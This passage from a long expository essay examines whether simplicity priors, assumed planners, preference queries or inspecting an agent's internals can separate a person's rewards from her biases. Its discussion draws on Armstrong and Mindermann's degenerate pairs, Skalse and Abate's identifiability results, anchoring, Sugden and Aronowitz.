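The size of c also matters more than the phrase "within a constant" suggests. If the correct pair is the simplest and the greedy pair is 20 bits longer, a simplicity prior favours the correct pair by about a million to one, and Proposition 7 allows this if c is 20 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted draft placed the degenerate pairs among a certain number of the simplest programs. This number grew exponentially with the constant, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked for an upper limit. The later version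 still gives no figure for c.

The lack of a figure weakens Proposition 8 less. Two minus signs add a few bits, but many languages have a command for finding the lowest value that is as short as the one for finding the highest, so the reversed pair may not be longer. Even if it were slightly longer, a command's spelling would be a strange basis for judging whether someone likes pain.

### Is the sensible pair more complex?

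The two propositions leave open how complex the *sensible* pair is, meaning the pair that matches human judgements about rationality. Both could hold even if it were the simplest pair of all, and then an observer who believes the simplest explanation would believe the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that for a human policy the sensible pair is not close to the minimum complexity. They have no proof, and they point out that anyone who could define "sensible" precisely would probably have solved the original problem.

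They first appeal to the amount of detail in human error. A planner and a reward function together determine how far each of a person's decisions falls short of her best option. For a real person, this is a huge amount of numerical information. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for things, and seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, however, her decisions never fall short.

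This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture is that it is more complex than the simplest pair. Even the simplest program that reproduces her policy also has to get her spending on chocolate and wine right. The sensible pair does answer questions that the policy leaves open, such as which purchases were mistakes, but an explanation can answer more questions without being longer. For example, we can work out where Mars would have gone without Jupiter from Newton's laws and the planets' starting positions, which take up far less space than a long table of the planets' actual positions that doesn't give us the answer.

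Armstrong and Mindermann's second, better argument is that people disagree about what is rational, so they would split the same policy in different ways. One study found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's choices, and that some changed their minds when they heard an argument for one side. If several sensible pairs fit a policy, we can't work out from the policy alone which one we want, and somebody has to supply the missing information. Twenty independent yes-or-no verdicts about what counts as a mistake would add about 20 bits.

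But these pairs probably agree about a lot, such as that she would rather not burn her hand. An observer who only wants to know about her hand can add up the weights of all the sensible pairs. A million pairs, each with a millionth of a simple pair's weight, together weigh as much as the simple pair. He would also have to add up the many variants of the degenerate pairs, and nobody has worked out which total is larger. The disagreement is therefore good evidence that any *particular* sensible pair is complex, but weaker evidence that we can't use simplicity to infer what they all agree on.

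The third argument is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to a sensible split. Armstrong and Mindermann call this failure indicative but not conclusive. It may be only weak evidence, because people would have failed to find the sensible pair even if it were the simplest. In that case, a simple method would be to go through all possible programs, starting with the shortest, until one reproduces the policy, but no computer could complete that search for a human being.

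Another argument may support the conjecture more strongly. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might describe a brain that has no separate parts for scoring outcomes and planning. We would then have to add a planner and a reward function to the description, which would make it longer. By contrast, the shortest way to generate the moves of the chess program with two modules may well be to write out those modules. Conjecture 9 is only about humans, so the chess program is not a counterexample, but it shows that the conjecture depends on people's internal structure.

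The same NeurIPS reviewer objected that the draft simply assumed the extra complexity, and that the margin seemed chosen to make a proof work. After reading the response, the reviewer found the reason for the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. The conjecture seems plausible, but the claim in the title, *Occam's razor is insufficient*, depends on it more than the two propositions might suggest. In a talk, Armstrong went further and said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational". Proposition 7 shows only that such explanations are close to the simplest.

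### Measuring simplicity differently

Several proposals change how we measure simplicity in order to exclude the degenerate pairs. One counts a program's running time as well as its length. The greedy pair looks wasteful by this standard. To choose among 100 actions, its planner computes the reward of each one, and each time the reward function runs the whole policy to check whether the action matches.

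Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds the running time to the program's length and one that adds only the logarithm of the running time. Under the second measure, with logarithms to base 2, running the policy 100 times instead of once adds less than 7 bits. The increase could be much greater under the first, but the indifferent pair avoids it under either measure because its planner doesn't use the rewards and so runs the policy only once.

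They also rescue the greedy pair by letting the planner read the reward function's source code. The planner can then recognize a reward function that merely checks actions against a policy, and run that policy directly. This doesn't quite fit their original definition of a planner, which receives rewards, not a program for computing them. But their case against the proposal doesn't depend on this step, because an observer who can't rule out the indifferent pair can't rule out that the person wants nothing.

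Others have suggested limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner. But the indifferent pair easily meets a limit on the reward function, because its rewards are all 0, and the greedy pair meets a limit on the planner, because its planner just picks the action with the highest reward.

We could exclude both by requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this leaves other absurd pairs. Suppose we divide a person's life into work and home. At work, the planner ignores the rewards and follows her policy. At home, the reward function rewards only what her policy would do, and the planner chooses the action with the highest reward. The planner then accounts for her behaviour at work and the reward function for her behaviour at home, so we can move the dividing line until the two are about equally complex.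 The requirement is also hard to justify, because a person could have elaborate tastes and make only a few simple mistakes, or want very little and pursue it in a complicated way.

None of these proposals deals with reversed signs. Reversing a pair barely changes the length or running time of either part, so if the sensible pair meets one of these requirements, its reverse also meets it or comes very close.

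A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests requiring instead that the person be much better than random at getting what the reward function rewards. This excludes the reversed pairs and also the indifferent pair, since no policy does better than any other when all the rewards are 0. The greedy pair still meets this requirement, so the commenter adds that the reward function must be simple. But the commenter recognizes that this tends to select simple by-products of what people do. For example, people are very good at increasing entropy, though few of them care about it.

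The commenter's first requirement is also more than a preference for simplicity, because it assumes that people are competent. Another commenter asks what would happen if human actions, for reasons we don't understand, made a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A machine that assumed we were competent might conclude that we wanted that future.

Armstrong accepts that a few obvious assumptions would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs. But he thinks many other bad pairs would remain, and that adding enough assumptions to exclude them would amount to specifying the right reward function by hand. He may be right, but his reason is that many of the remaining pairs are simpler than the sensible one, which again relies on something like Conjecture 9.

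The proof is also about Kolmogorov complexity, which no computer can calculate in general. Machine learning researchers instead use *regularization*, a range of techniques that discourage a system from adopting complicated models. In a note on Armstrong's post, an editor says that the proof doesn't clearly extend to every such technique, although the argument gives reason to think they would fail too. Armstrong says without qualification that regularization is insufficient. The editor's caution seems justified, because a technique might penalize a planner that contains a whole policy. But it would favour the sensible pair only if it penalized that pair less, and its designers would need some reason to expect this.

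### Why identical predictions still matter

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares the problem with a joke theory of gravity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so no observation could count against the angels without also counting against general relativity. We prefer general relativity because it is simpler, but a physicist could use either. One might therefore think that the choice between compatible pairs matters just as little.

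If we only wanted to predict the person, any pair that correctly predicts her behaviour would be enough. But Armstrong points out that if we build a machine to maximize her reward function, pairs that predict the same behaviour can lead it to do very different things, just as the smoker's four pairs differ on whether a friend should take away her cigarettes.

A commenter gives a more worrying example, in which a woman avoids heroin but would enjoy it and act as though she wanted more if she tried it. A machine could infer that she has wanted heroin all along and is making a mistake by avoiding it. That explanation makes the same predictions as the explanation that she is wise to avoid it, but nobody would want a machine to act on the first one.

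Critics can also use the comparison with physics to claim that the simplicity argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and here too we can construct a degenerate explanation, in which the world starts with nothing in it and a single law makes everything happen exactly as it did. If that law contains the compact program that generates the events, the explanation is almost as simple as the true one. But it wrongly implies that events would have been the same if the world had started differently. Few people would conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

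Physicists can see how the same law works with many starting conditions, for example by throwing a ball at different speeds, but we can't see how a person's planner works with other reward functions, because her policy is the planner's output for the reward function she has. The comparison with physics is closer for the universe as a whole, which started only once, and simplicity may be less reliable there than we usually suppose. The comparison also doesn't help an observer tell a planner-reward pair from its reverse.

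A reader called Veedrac objects that Armstrong compares the wrong things. Simplicity may not distinguish two mathematical functions with opposite signs, but it could still distinguish a physical person who pursues good outcomes competently from one who pursues bad outcomes with reversed competence. Veedrac compares this with temperature. We can assign higher numbers to hotter things or to colder ones, but some things really are hotter than others. Armstrong replies in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the agent.

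That reply goes further than the theorem or the simplicity argument supports, since a fact may exist even if behaviour and simplicity don't reveal it. But Veedrac's comparison doesn't solve the observer's problem either. We can tell which end of a temperature scale is hot because we have evidence besides the numbers, such as which objects melt ice. To determine the direction of a reward function, we would likewise need evidence about the person besides her policy.

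*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows the need for other evidence without mentioning planners. It considers how to infer a person's preferred action from an archive of observations. Suppose the archive would look the same in two possible worlds, but the person prefers a different action in each. Like the assistant facing two opposite reward functions, a method based on the archive can't do well in both worlds. In one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however long the archive is. A preference for simplicity can determine which world the method favors, but it can't remove this limit. Reliable statements of preference, experiments or a justified restriction on the possible worlds could.

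Even with a strong assumption about someone's rationality, an observer may recover only part of what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents who are still learning to act well, and assumes, roughly, that their average regret shrinks towards zero. An observer can then work out which action an agent prefers in each state, but in general nothing more. He can't tell whether she finds the other actions slightly worse or much worse, because she may stop taking them in either case. To estimate the rewards, he needs a further assumption about how often she chooses worse actions.

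## Assumptions that recover part of the split

An observer who can't infer a person's planner from her behaviour can assume one and then work out what she wants. Most researchers in inverse reinforcement learning do this, usually assuming either that she always takes the best action or that she takes better actions more often than worse ones. How much this recovers depends on where the observer will use the answer and on what happens if the assumption is wrong.

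### What a known planner reveals

Suppose a woman walks to work every day, although she could cycle or drive. If we assume she always does what is best for her, we learn that she likes walking most. We don't learn whether driving is slightly or much worse, or whether she prefers it to cycling, so we wouldn't know which to offer her if the footpath flooded. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even if an optimal agent shows us every action she considers best, her policy determines her reward function only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal in every state.

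We learn more from someone who makes mistakes, if we know how she makes them. *Noisy rationality* is the assumption that she takes action a in state s with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β × A(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × A(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b available in s. A(s, a) is 0 for a best action. For any other action, it is minus the expected reward she loses by taking it. The number β is positive and measures her reliability. If it is close to 0 she chooses almost at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses the best action.

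Suppose β is 1 and the woman walks on 67% of days, cycles on 24% and drives on 9%. According to the formula, cycling is worth 1 less to her than walking, and driving is worth 2 less. If we didn't know β, we could still say that the gap in value between walking and driving is twice the gap between walking and cycling.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of change to the reward function still leave her behaviour the same. One is *potential shaping*, in which amounts subtracted from earlier rewards cancel amounts added to later ones, as with the smoker's evenings at parties. The other is *redistribution*, which is possible when rewards depend on what happens after an act. Suppose it rains on half of all days and the woman must decide, before she knows the weather, whether to go for a walk. A walk worth 1 in dry weather and 0 in rain is worth 0.5 on average, and so is a walk worth −9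 in dry weather and 10 in rain.

Neither change affects how any two policies compare, as long as her environment and discounting stay the same. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore regard this ambiguity as harmless for a machine that will use the reward function in the environment where it learned it.

The choice between these reward functions can matter in a new environment. If the woman moves to a town where 90% of days are dry, a walk is worth 0.9 under the sensible reward function and −7.1 under the strange one. A machine that had inferred the strange one would keep her indoors. A change in discounting can also cause problems. The smoker's reward of 1 for a party and the penalty of 0.9 on the evening before cancel if tomorrow's rewards count for 0.9 of today's, but a machine that counts them at 0.99 would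 calculate a gain of 0.09 from every party. A reward of 1,000 and a penalty of 900 would fit her behaviour equally well, but the gain would then be 90.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that after any change in the discount factor, however small, a reward function that fits the observed behaviour can be at a distance of 1 from the true one, except in worlds where acts don't affect what happens next. The same is true after any change in how the world responds to acts, though Skalse and colleagues note that this result depends on letting rewards vary with what follows the act. An observer could exclude payments of 1,000 by limiting the size of rewards, but would need a reason for the limit.

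### When the person plans differently

No one is exactly noisily rational, so it matters how wrong the assumption can be before it misleads an observer. Skalse and Abate give exact conditions. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will still rank all of a person's policies correctly if his only error is about β. He will still identify her best actions under the weaker condition that, in every state, she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If he instead assumes that she is perfectly optimal, any departure from optimality can mislead him.

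The weaker condition allows for quite irregular mistakes. If the woman walks on 60% of days, drives on 30% and cycles on 10%, although she would rather cycle than drive, we will be right that she likes walking best but wrong about what to offer her when a flood rules out walking. But habit can break the condition. Suppose she can only walk or cycle and would slightly prefer to cycle, but she walks on 80% of days because she always has. With β at 1, the formula gives walking a utility about 1.4 higher than cycling, which wrongly treats a habit of her planner as a preference.

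A modest error about discounting can distort the answer much more, because it compounds. Suppose a comfortable retirement in 50 years is worth 1,000 to someone who counts each year's rewards at 0.9 of the previous year's. It is worth only about 5 to her now, so she spends her savings on a holiday worth 10. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.95 calculates that a retirement worth 1,000 would be worth 77 to her now. He concludes from her choice that she values retirement at no more than 130, and her adviser might then stop mentioning pensions.

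*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, one of their proofs shows this only for reward functions close to indifference. For example, someone who walks on 50.1% of days and cycles on the rest slightly prefers walking, and a shift of 0.2 percentage points in her behaviour would reverse the inferred preference. Their measure counts this reversal as the largest possible error because it does not include the strength of her preference. The results about discounting are more serious because they also apply to people with strong preferences.

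Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the models improved.

### Asking people instead

An observer who asks people what they prefer still needs to know how their answers depend on what they want. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied systems that learn from people's choices between two short clips of behaviour. Most such systems assume that people favour the clip with the higher total reward. In one of their examples, the first clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward by the end of its clip. Most of us would still prefer the second clip, so an observer who made the usual assumption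 would wrongly conclude that the scrape earned more reward than the drive towards the wall.

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead favour the clip with less regret, the one that departs less from the best available decisions. They prove that unlimited such answers identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, and that answers based on total reward don't always do so. Their rule also predicted real people's choices better than total reward did in a simple grid world. The rule assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is less likely in fields they know little about.

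### Learning the planner from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) was an early direct attempt to learn the planner. It describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably misjudged how long it would take. An observer who attributed her behaviour to steep discounting might instead infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that inference might delete the paper so that she could write it again.

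They began by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out planners that behave arbitrarily from one task to the next, especially if the observer also favours simple planners. But the sign-reversed pair survives, just as it did when we required the mouse to plan in the same way in every maze. So Shah and colleagues tried two further assumptions:

- The observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks. He learns her planner there and uses it to infer her rewards elsewhere.
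- The person is close to optimal. The observer starts with a planner trained on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

They tested both on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. One agent was optimal. Two discounted steeply, one naive like Alice and one sophisticated like Beth. One looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version, for twelve in all. Every method had 8,000 demonstrations, and the method with known rewards used 7,000 of them to learn the planner. A neural network represented the planner.

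The table shows how much of the available reward an optimal agent would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over the agents in each group.

| Method | Six noise-free agents | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal agent | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
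| Network that starts near optimal, then learns | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network that learns with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes an optimal agent | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit. The results for noise-free agents support that conclusion, since an exact but slightly wrong planner beat every network, but the results for noisy agents don't. The comparison also lacks the most natural alternative, an exact planner that assumes noisy rationality.

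The network that learned with no near-optimal start predicted behavior well but recovered a poor split, as the theorem allows. It predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the network that started near optimal, yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Its score was also identical for all twelve agents, which suggests that its predictions came almost entirely from its planner, as in the indifferent pair.

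The researchers simulated these agents and gave them constant biases. Real people may plan more carefully at work than at home.

More recent methods still use outside information. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a system on known rewards, and it needs new demonstrations to come from people who plan like those in the training data. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot watches a person's demonstrations, directs her attention to features she may have neglected, and then asks for more demonstrations. The method assumes that she wants the same things throughout but acts on them more reliably the second time. Its designers chose the levels of reliability with the help of simulated human feedback. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), someone specifies how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best policy, which replaces a formula for mistakes.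 The method keeps every reward function under which each demonstrator stays within her limit. A reward function that is 0 everywhere always passes, and the limits must come from a source other than the demonstrators' behaviour.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumption a *normative assumption*. It concerns what counts as rational, or which preferences are likely, and can't be inferred from observation alone.

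Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" fits some of these assumptions better than others. "She plans the same way on similar grids" describes the person and could be false. "A random number is no reason to pay more for chocolate" is a judgement about what ought to influence her. "She is close to optimal" sounds like a description, but we can't test it against her behaviour, because we need her reward function to know what would be optimal.

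### Why a random number is a bias and a bad taste is not

*Anchoring* is the tendency of a number someone has just heard to influence the price they name. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares three things that could change what a person will pay for chocolates: first considering the last two digits of their social security number, dealing with a rude seller, and finding that the chocolates taste disgusting. He expects almost everyone to call the effect of the digits a bias and the effect of the taste a preference, but to disagree about the effect of the rudeness.

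In each case the price changes when one detail does, so the pattern of behaviour doesn't explain why our verdicts differ. We seem to be asking whether the detail gives her a reason to pay more or less. Taste plainly does, and rudeness might if she doesn't want to reward it. Like Broome's rule for distinguishing outcomes, this test makes our account of what she wants depend on a standard of rationality.

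Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, shows how many explanations are available. With some invented prices, suppose a woman bids $8 for milk chocolate and $5 for dark, adds $1 if she has just heard a high number, and subtracts $1 if she has heard a low one. The seller describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark as "sour". Six accounts give the same bids:

| Chocolate she values more | Other things she wants | Her biases |
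|---|---|---|
| Milk | None | Anchoring |
| Milk | To name prices near numbers she has heard | None |
| Dark | None | Anchoring, and a $3 pull from the words |
| Dark | To name prices near numbers she has heard | A $3 pull from the words |
| Dark | Chocolate with a pleasant description | Anchoring |
| Dark | Both of these | None |

In the last four, she values dark chocolate at $8 and milk at $5, and the words move each bid by $3.

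We could try to separate these accounts by letting her choose the number. If she enjoys bidding close to the number, she should choose a low one, because she can then bid less and still have that pleasure. If she is merely biased, she might choose one close to what she thinks the chocolate is worth, or choose at random. Someone could still defend the first account by adding a desire to choose numbers that way. We would find that far-fetched, but Armstrong points out that this judgment relies on what we already believe about people, such as that they want money and consider the number irrelevant. A machine that only watched her bids wouldn't have those beliefs.

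He suggests giving a machine the mental models that people use to understand each other. People largely agree about when others are being irrational, which he takes as a sign that their models are similar. Using these models would also make facts about the inside of a person's head relevant to what she wants.

### Is there a true preference to find?

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that such a machine would have anything to recover. His paper *Debiasing or regularisation?* (2022) examines a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 for measuring how people value states of health.

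A survey might ask people to consider a gamble between full health and death, and to say what chance of full health would make it as good as living with a bad back for certain. It then asks which state of health, for certain, would be as good as that gamble. A consistent person would name the bad back again, but people usually name something better. Bleichrodt and his co-authors attribute this to *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. Suppose death has a utility of 0, a bad back 0.8 and full health 1, and that losses count double. In the first question, the bad back is the starting point, so the gamble offers a gain of 0.2 or a loss of 0.8, which counts as 1.6. The person is indifferent when the chance of full health is about 0.89. In the second question, everything better than death is a gain, so loss aversion has no effect and the person names a state with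 a utility of about 0.89.

Their method estimates her loss aversion, removes it and keeps the utility function, which gives the bad back a utility of 0.8. It also estimates and removes distortions of probability. This splits the decision process into a planner and a utility function, with expected utility as the standard for the planner.

Sugden objects to calling the result her true preference. Expected utility theory requires her preferences to be consistent, but many sets of preferences meet that requirement, and the theory doesn't determine which is hers. If she told the interviewer that she has no firm view, and that she leans one way when he asks the first question and the other way when he asks the second, nothing in the theory would show that she had made a mistake.

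The boundary between taste and bias also depends on the model. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's version of the same psychological theory, most caution about modest sums comes from people's reactions to gains and losses, which the two would treat as distortions. Bleichrodt and his co-authors allow the utility function to reflect that caution, partly because this makes the theory easier to link to expected utility.

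Sugden thinks their method makes better sense as *regularisation*, which is different from the machine learning technique of that name. A health official dividing a budget should be able to justify his decisions consistently, so he may adjust citizens' preferences to meet a standard he has chosen. He doesn't have to claim that the citizens were wrong, but he also can't justify interfering in their private choices by saying that he is only giving them what they truly want.

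Armstrong and Sugden agree that behaviour doesn't supply the standard, but they disagree about what we can learn from our shared verdicts. Sugden has the stronger argument about the exact price of the chocolate. Almost everyone may agree that a random number shouldn't move the woman's bid from $7 to $9, but it doesn't follow that she really values the chocolate at $8, because she may have no settled price until someone asks.

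His view is a less convincing reason to give up on true preferences altogether. He accepts that people can be wrong about facts, and a person who drinks from a bottle without knowing that it contains poison doesn't want what she is about to get. His official also relies on the normative assumption that people generally choose what is good for them. If someone's choices already meet the standard of consistency, the official leaves them unchanged and treats them as a guide to her welfare. This assumption excludes the sign-reversed pair. It is reasonable, and Armstrong's machine would need it too.

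## Whether looking inside the agent settles the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer who knows everything an agent would do but nothing about how she decides. If he could also read her program or scan her brain, he might be able to rule out some of the planner-reward pairs that fit her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker in an appendix.

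### Alice's two algorithms

Their player is also called Alice, but she is not the Alice in the doughnut shop. She can call, which means matching Bob's bet and comparing hands, or fold and give up the money on the table. She has a full house of three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. The chance of that is 1 in 990 if his cards are random, but he has been playing very confidently.

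Alice calls, perhaps because she wants money and trusts the odds. She may instead want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

Now suppose we can read the program that Alice follows, and it is one of these:

- Money program: estimate the chance of winning from the cards. If it is above 1/2, call. Otherwise, fold.
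- Love program: estimate the chance of winning from Bob's behaviour. If it is below 1/2, call. Otherwise, fold.

Both programs call in this hand, but the code seems to tell us which Alice we are dealing with.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because we could also tell these programs apart by dealing Alice worse cards. If Bob stays confident, the money program folds and the love program still calls. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that we could learn a human Alice's motives from how she responds to Bob's flirting or what she confesses to her friends, but he says we would be relying on assumptions about how humans work. An Alice who wants love could behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants money, though she wouldn't be human as we understand it. To show that looking inside helps, we therefore need two programs that behave identically in every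 situation but serve different goals.

We can try to make such a pair by renaming a variable in the money program to "chance of losing". The program still does the same arithmetic and makes the same moves. If we believe the new label, Alice calls when she expects to lose, and she mistakes strong hands for weak ones. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the code reveals her preferences only if we are confident that its names mean what they seem to mean. Preferences are harder to read from a human Alice's brain, because neurons aren't labeled.

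### What gives a variable its meaning

Armstrong takes up this problem in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, with a program that can rely on either estimate. In the hand above, the estimate from the cards is high and the estimate from Bob's behaviour is low, so there are four possible versions:

| Estimate used | Call if the estimate is above 1/2 | Call if the estimate is below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
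| From the cards | Calls, apparently to win | Folds, apparently to lose |
| From Bob's behaviour | Folds, apparently to win | Calls, apparently to lose |

The estimate from the cards is easy to interpret, since it rises with the quality of Alice's hand. The other is harder to interpret, because we can see only that it depends on how confident Bob looks. If Alice regards Bob as a habitual bluffer, a low number might mean that his hand is poor. The version in the bottom left would then be folding a hand that Alice expects to win.

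Seeing more of the program could settle this. The estimate might change with experience, so that after a confident Bob turns out to have good cards, his confidence lowers the estimate more the next time. Or it might also depend on Alice's cards and rise when they are better. In either case, it would be reasonable to read the estimate as her chance of winning. Such evidence also counts against renaming the variable "chance of losing", because we would then have to say that Alice records a loss whenever she takes the money.

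A program that learns badly can still have a clear meaning. Armstrong's other example is Codenames, a game in which Bob gives a one-word clue to help Alice pick a word. He says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin", but she picks "New York" because she has a poor idea of which words he associates, and each round makes that idea worse. If we saw only this part of her program, we might as well call it a list of what Bob *doesn't* mean. But if it belongs to a larger model of Bob, which Alice uses whenever she sees him or thinks about what he will do, we could say that she is trying to understand him and failing. Armstrong concludes that when an agent's inner structure is rich enough and well connected to the world, only a few interpretations make sense.

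This is plausible for what Alice believes, but we can know her beliefs without knowing what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that she pursues her goal rationally, given her estimate of Bob's hand. Without that assumption, we could know that she expects to win when she calls and still have two explanations. She may want to win and choose well, or want to lose and always choose the option she expects to be worse for that goal. The instruction to call when the chance of winning is above 1/2 fits both, so understanding every variable doesn't rule out the sign-reversed pair.

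Armstrong suggests looking for something closer to preferences. When people imagine situations, they label some outcomes as better than others, and he would use these labels as the starting point for working out what they want. A commenter replies that we would still have to decide which labels are a person's own. When Alice imagines what Bob wants, her model of him also contains labels, but those aren't her preferences. We would also have to decide whether a reflex expresses a value.

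Armstrong agrees that he is making a normative assumption when he takes the labels to correspond to what people really want. This assumption at least connects wants to something neuroscientists could look for, although the commenter expects most of them to say they couldn't find it within ten years. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong calls the approach very preliminary.

### Where a bias sits

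Inspecting a mechanism is more helpful when we want to know where a particular bias comes from. For Armstrong and Mindermann, a bias is any difference between a person's planner and a perfectly rational one. Several mechanisms could produce the same bias. When the woman bids more for chocolate after hearing a high number, the number may have changed her belief about what the chocolate is worth. She may enjoy naming a price close to it. Or she may start her search for a price at that number and stop too soon, in which case more time to think should change her bid. We would learn much more from seeing which of these was happening than we can from her bids.

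Other biases occur in different parts of the decision process. A person who works out only a few consequences of a decision has a limited search. Noisy rationality affects the last step, when she selects an action. Weakness of will can be extra weight on short-term wants, and a prejudice can have exactly the same form as a preference. We may call the prejudice a bias only because the person would rather not have it.

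The last two cases are hard to classify. We could find the component that makes someone favour one group of people over another, understand exactly how it works, and still not know whether it belongs in her planner or her reward function. Defining her preferences as whatever remains once we remove her biases is circular if we also define a bias as a departure from her preferences. Under one common definition, she prefers what she would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and full self-control. To apply it, we must already know which of her impulses are failures of self-control.

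### One diner, two readings

Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, describes a case in which we know the whole mathematical model of an agent and still can't say where her preferences are. A diner believes a restaurant offers only Xi'an noodles and eggplant, and she leans slightly towards the eggplant. She then notices a third dish, Lanzhou noodles, which she has always liked less than Xi'an noodles, and she starts to lean towards the Xi'an noodles.

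Psychologists have often observed this kind of reversal. It seems irrational, because a dish she won't order shouldn't change how she ranks the other two. Decision theorists call this requirement the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

In 2016, Andrew Howes and colleagues proposed a model that can explain the reversal. The diner has stable preferences but can't observe them directly. She gets only noisy samples of how much she would value each dish and a rough sense of how the dishes rank. The third dish gives her a clue about her own tastes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values the eggplant at about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 and thinks the Xi'an noodles are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, so their average value is 0.5. She thinks the same of the Lanzhou noodles, but notices that she likes the Xi'an noodles better. The better of two such dishes is worth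 2/3 on average, so if she learns nothing new about the eggplant, she should now order the Xi'an noodles.

Aronowitz calls this the *structural* reading. Her alternative is the *dispositional* reading, which she adapts from Thomas Icard's work on degrees of belief. It keeps all the mathematics and changes only what counts as the diner's preferences. On this reading, her preferences are her tendencies to produce those samples, and there is no hidden ranking behind them.

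Icard compares this with a Galton box, in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in the shape of a bell curve. Each ball's landing position is a sample from the curve, but the box contains only pegs, not a copy of the curve.

The two readings disagree about how the diner is rational:

| Standard | Structural reading | Dispositional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences stay the same when the menu grows | Yes | No |
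| She chooses as well as her access to her preferences allows | Yes | No |
| Her choices always reflect her preferences | No | Yes |

In the second row, the diner can't filter out the noise on the structural reading, so nobody could choose better with the information she has. On the dispositional reading, nothing is hidden from her. An ideal observer could work out how she would choose if she took unlimited samples, and Aronowitz tentatively suggests that those choices would be better by the diner's own standards.

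The difference could matter to a friend who orders for her. Suppose she would always rank the Xi'an noodles first if she had unlimited samples. On the structural reading, the friend should order them from either menu, because she wanted them all along. On the dispositional reading, what she wants may depend on the menu, and the friend has a reason to order eggplant when the menu has only two dishes.

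The diner meets different standards for an ideal agent on each reading, and Aronowitz sees no principled way to say whether consistent preferences matter more than choices that match them. Even if there were a way, choosing the reading that makes the diner more rational would beg the question when psychologists are trying to find out how rational people are.

Aronowitz also argues that ideal agents have no inner workings to compare with the diner's. Decision theorists defend their standards by showing, for example, that an agent who violates them will accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Such arguments apply to any agent who would accept the bets, whatever goes on inside her.

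If neuroscientists found an explicit, orderly ranking of dishes in the diner's brain, the dispositional reading would look needlessly complicated. But if they found none, the structural reading could survive, because decision theory doesn't require a preference to take the form of a list. Aronowitz thinks we lack a theory of what it would take for a brain to represent a preference, and that more brain scans won't supply one.

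Simplicity and explanatory depth favour one reading only at the extremes, and most people are somewhere in between. It would be odd to deny that someone had a stable ranking if her choices were nearly always consistent. But if they were wildly inconsistent, a hidden ranking that hardly affected them would explain little.

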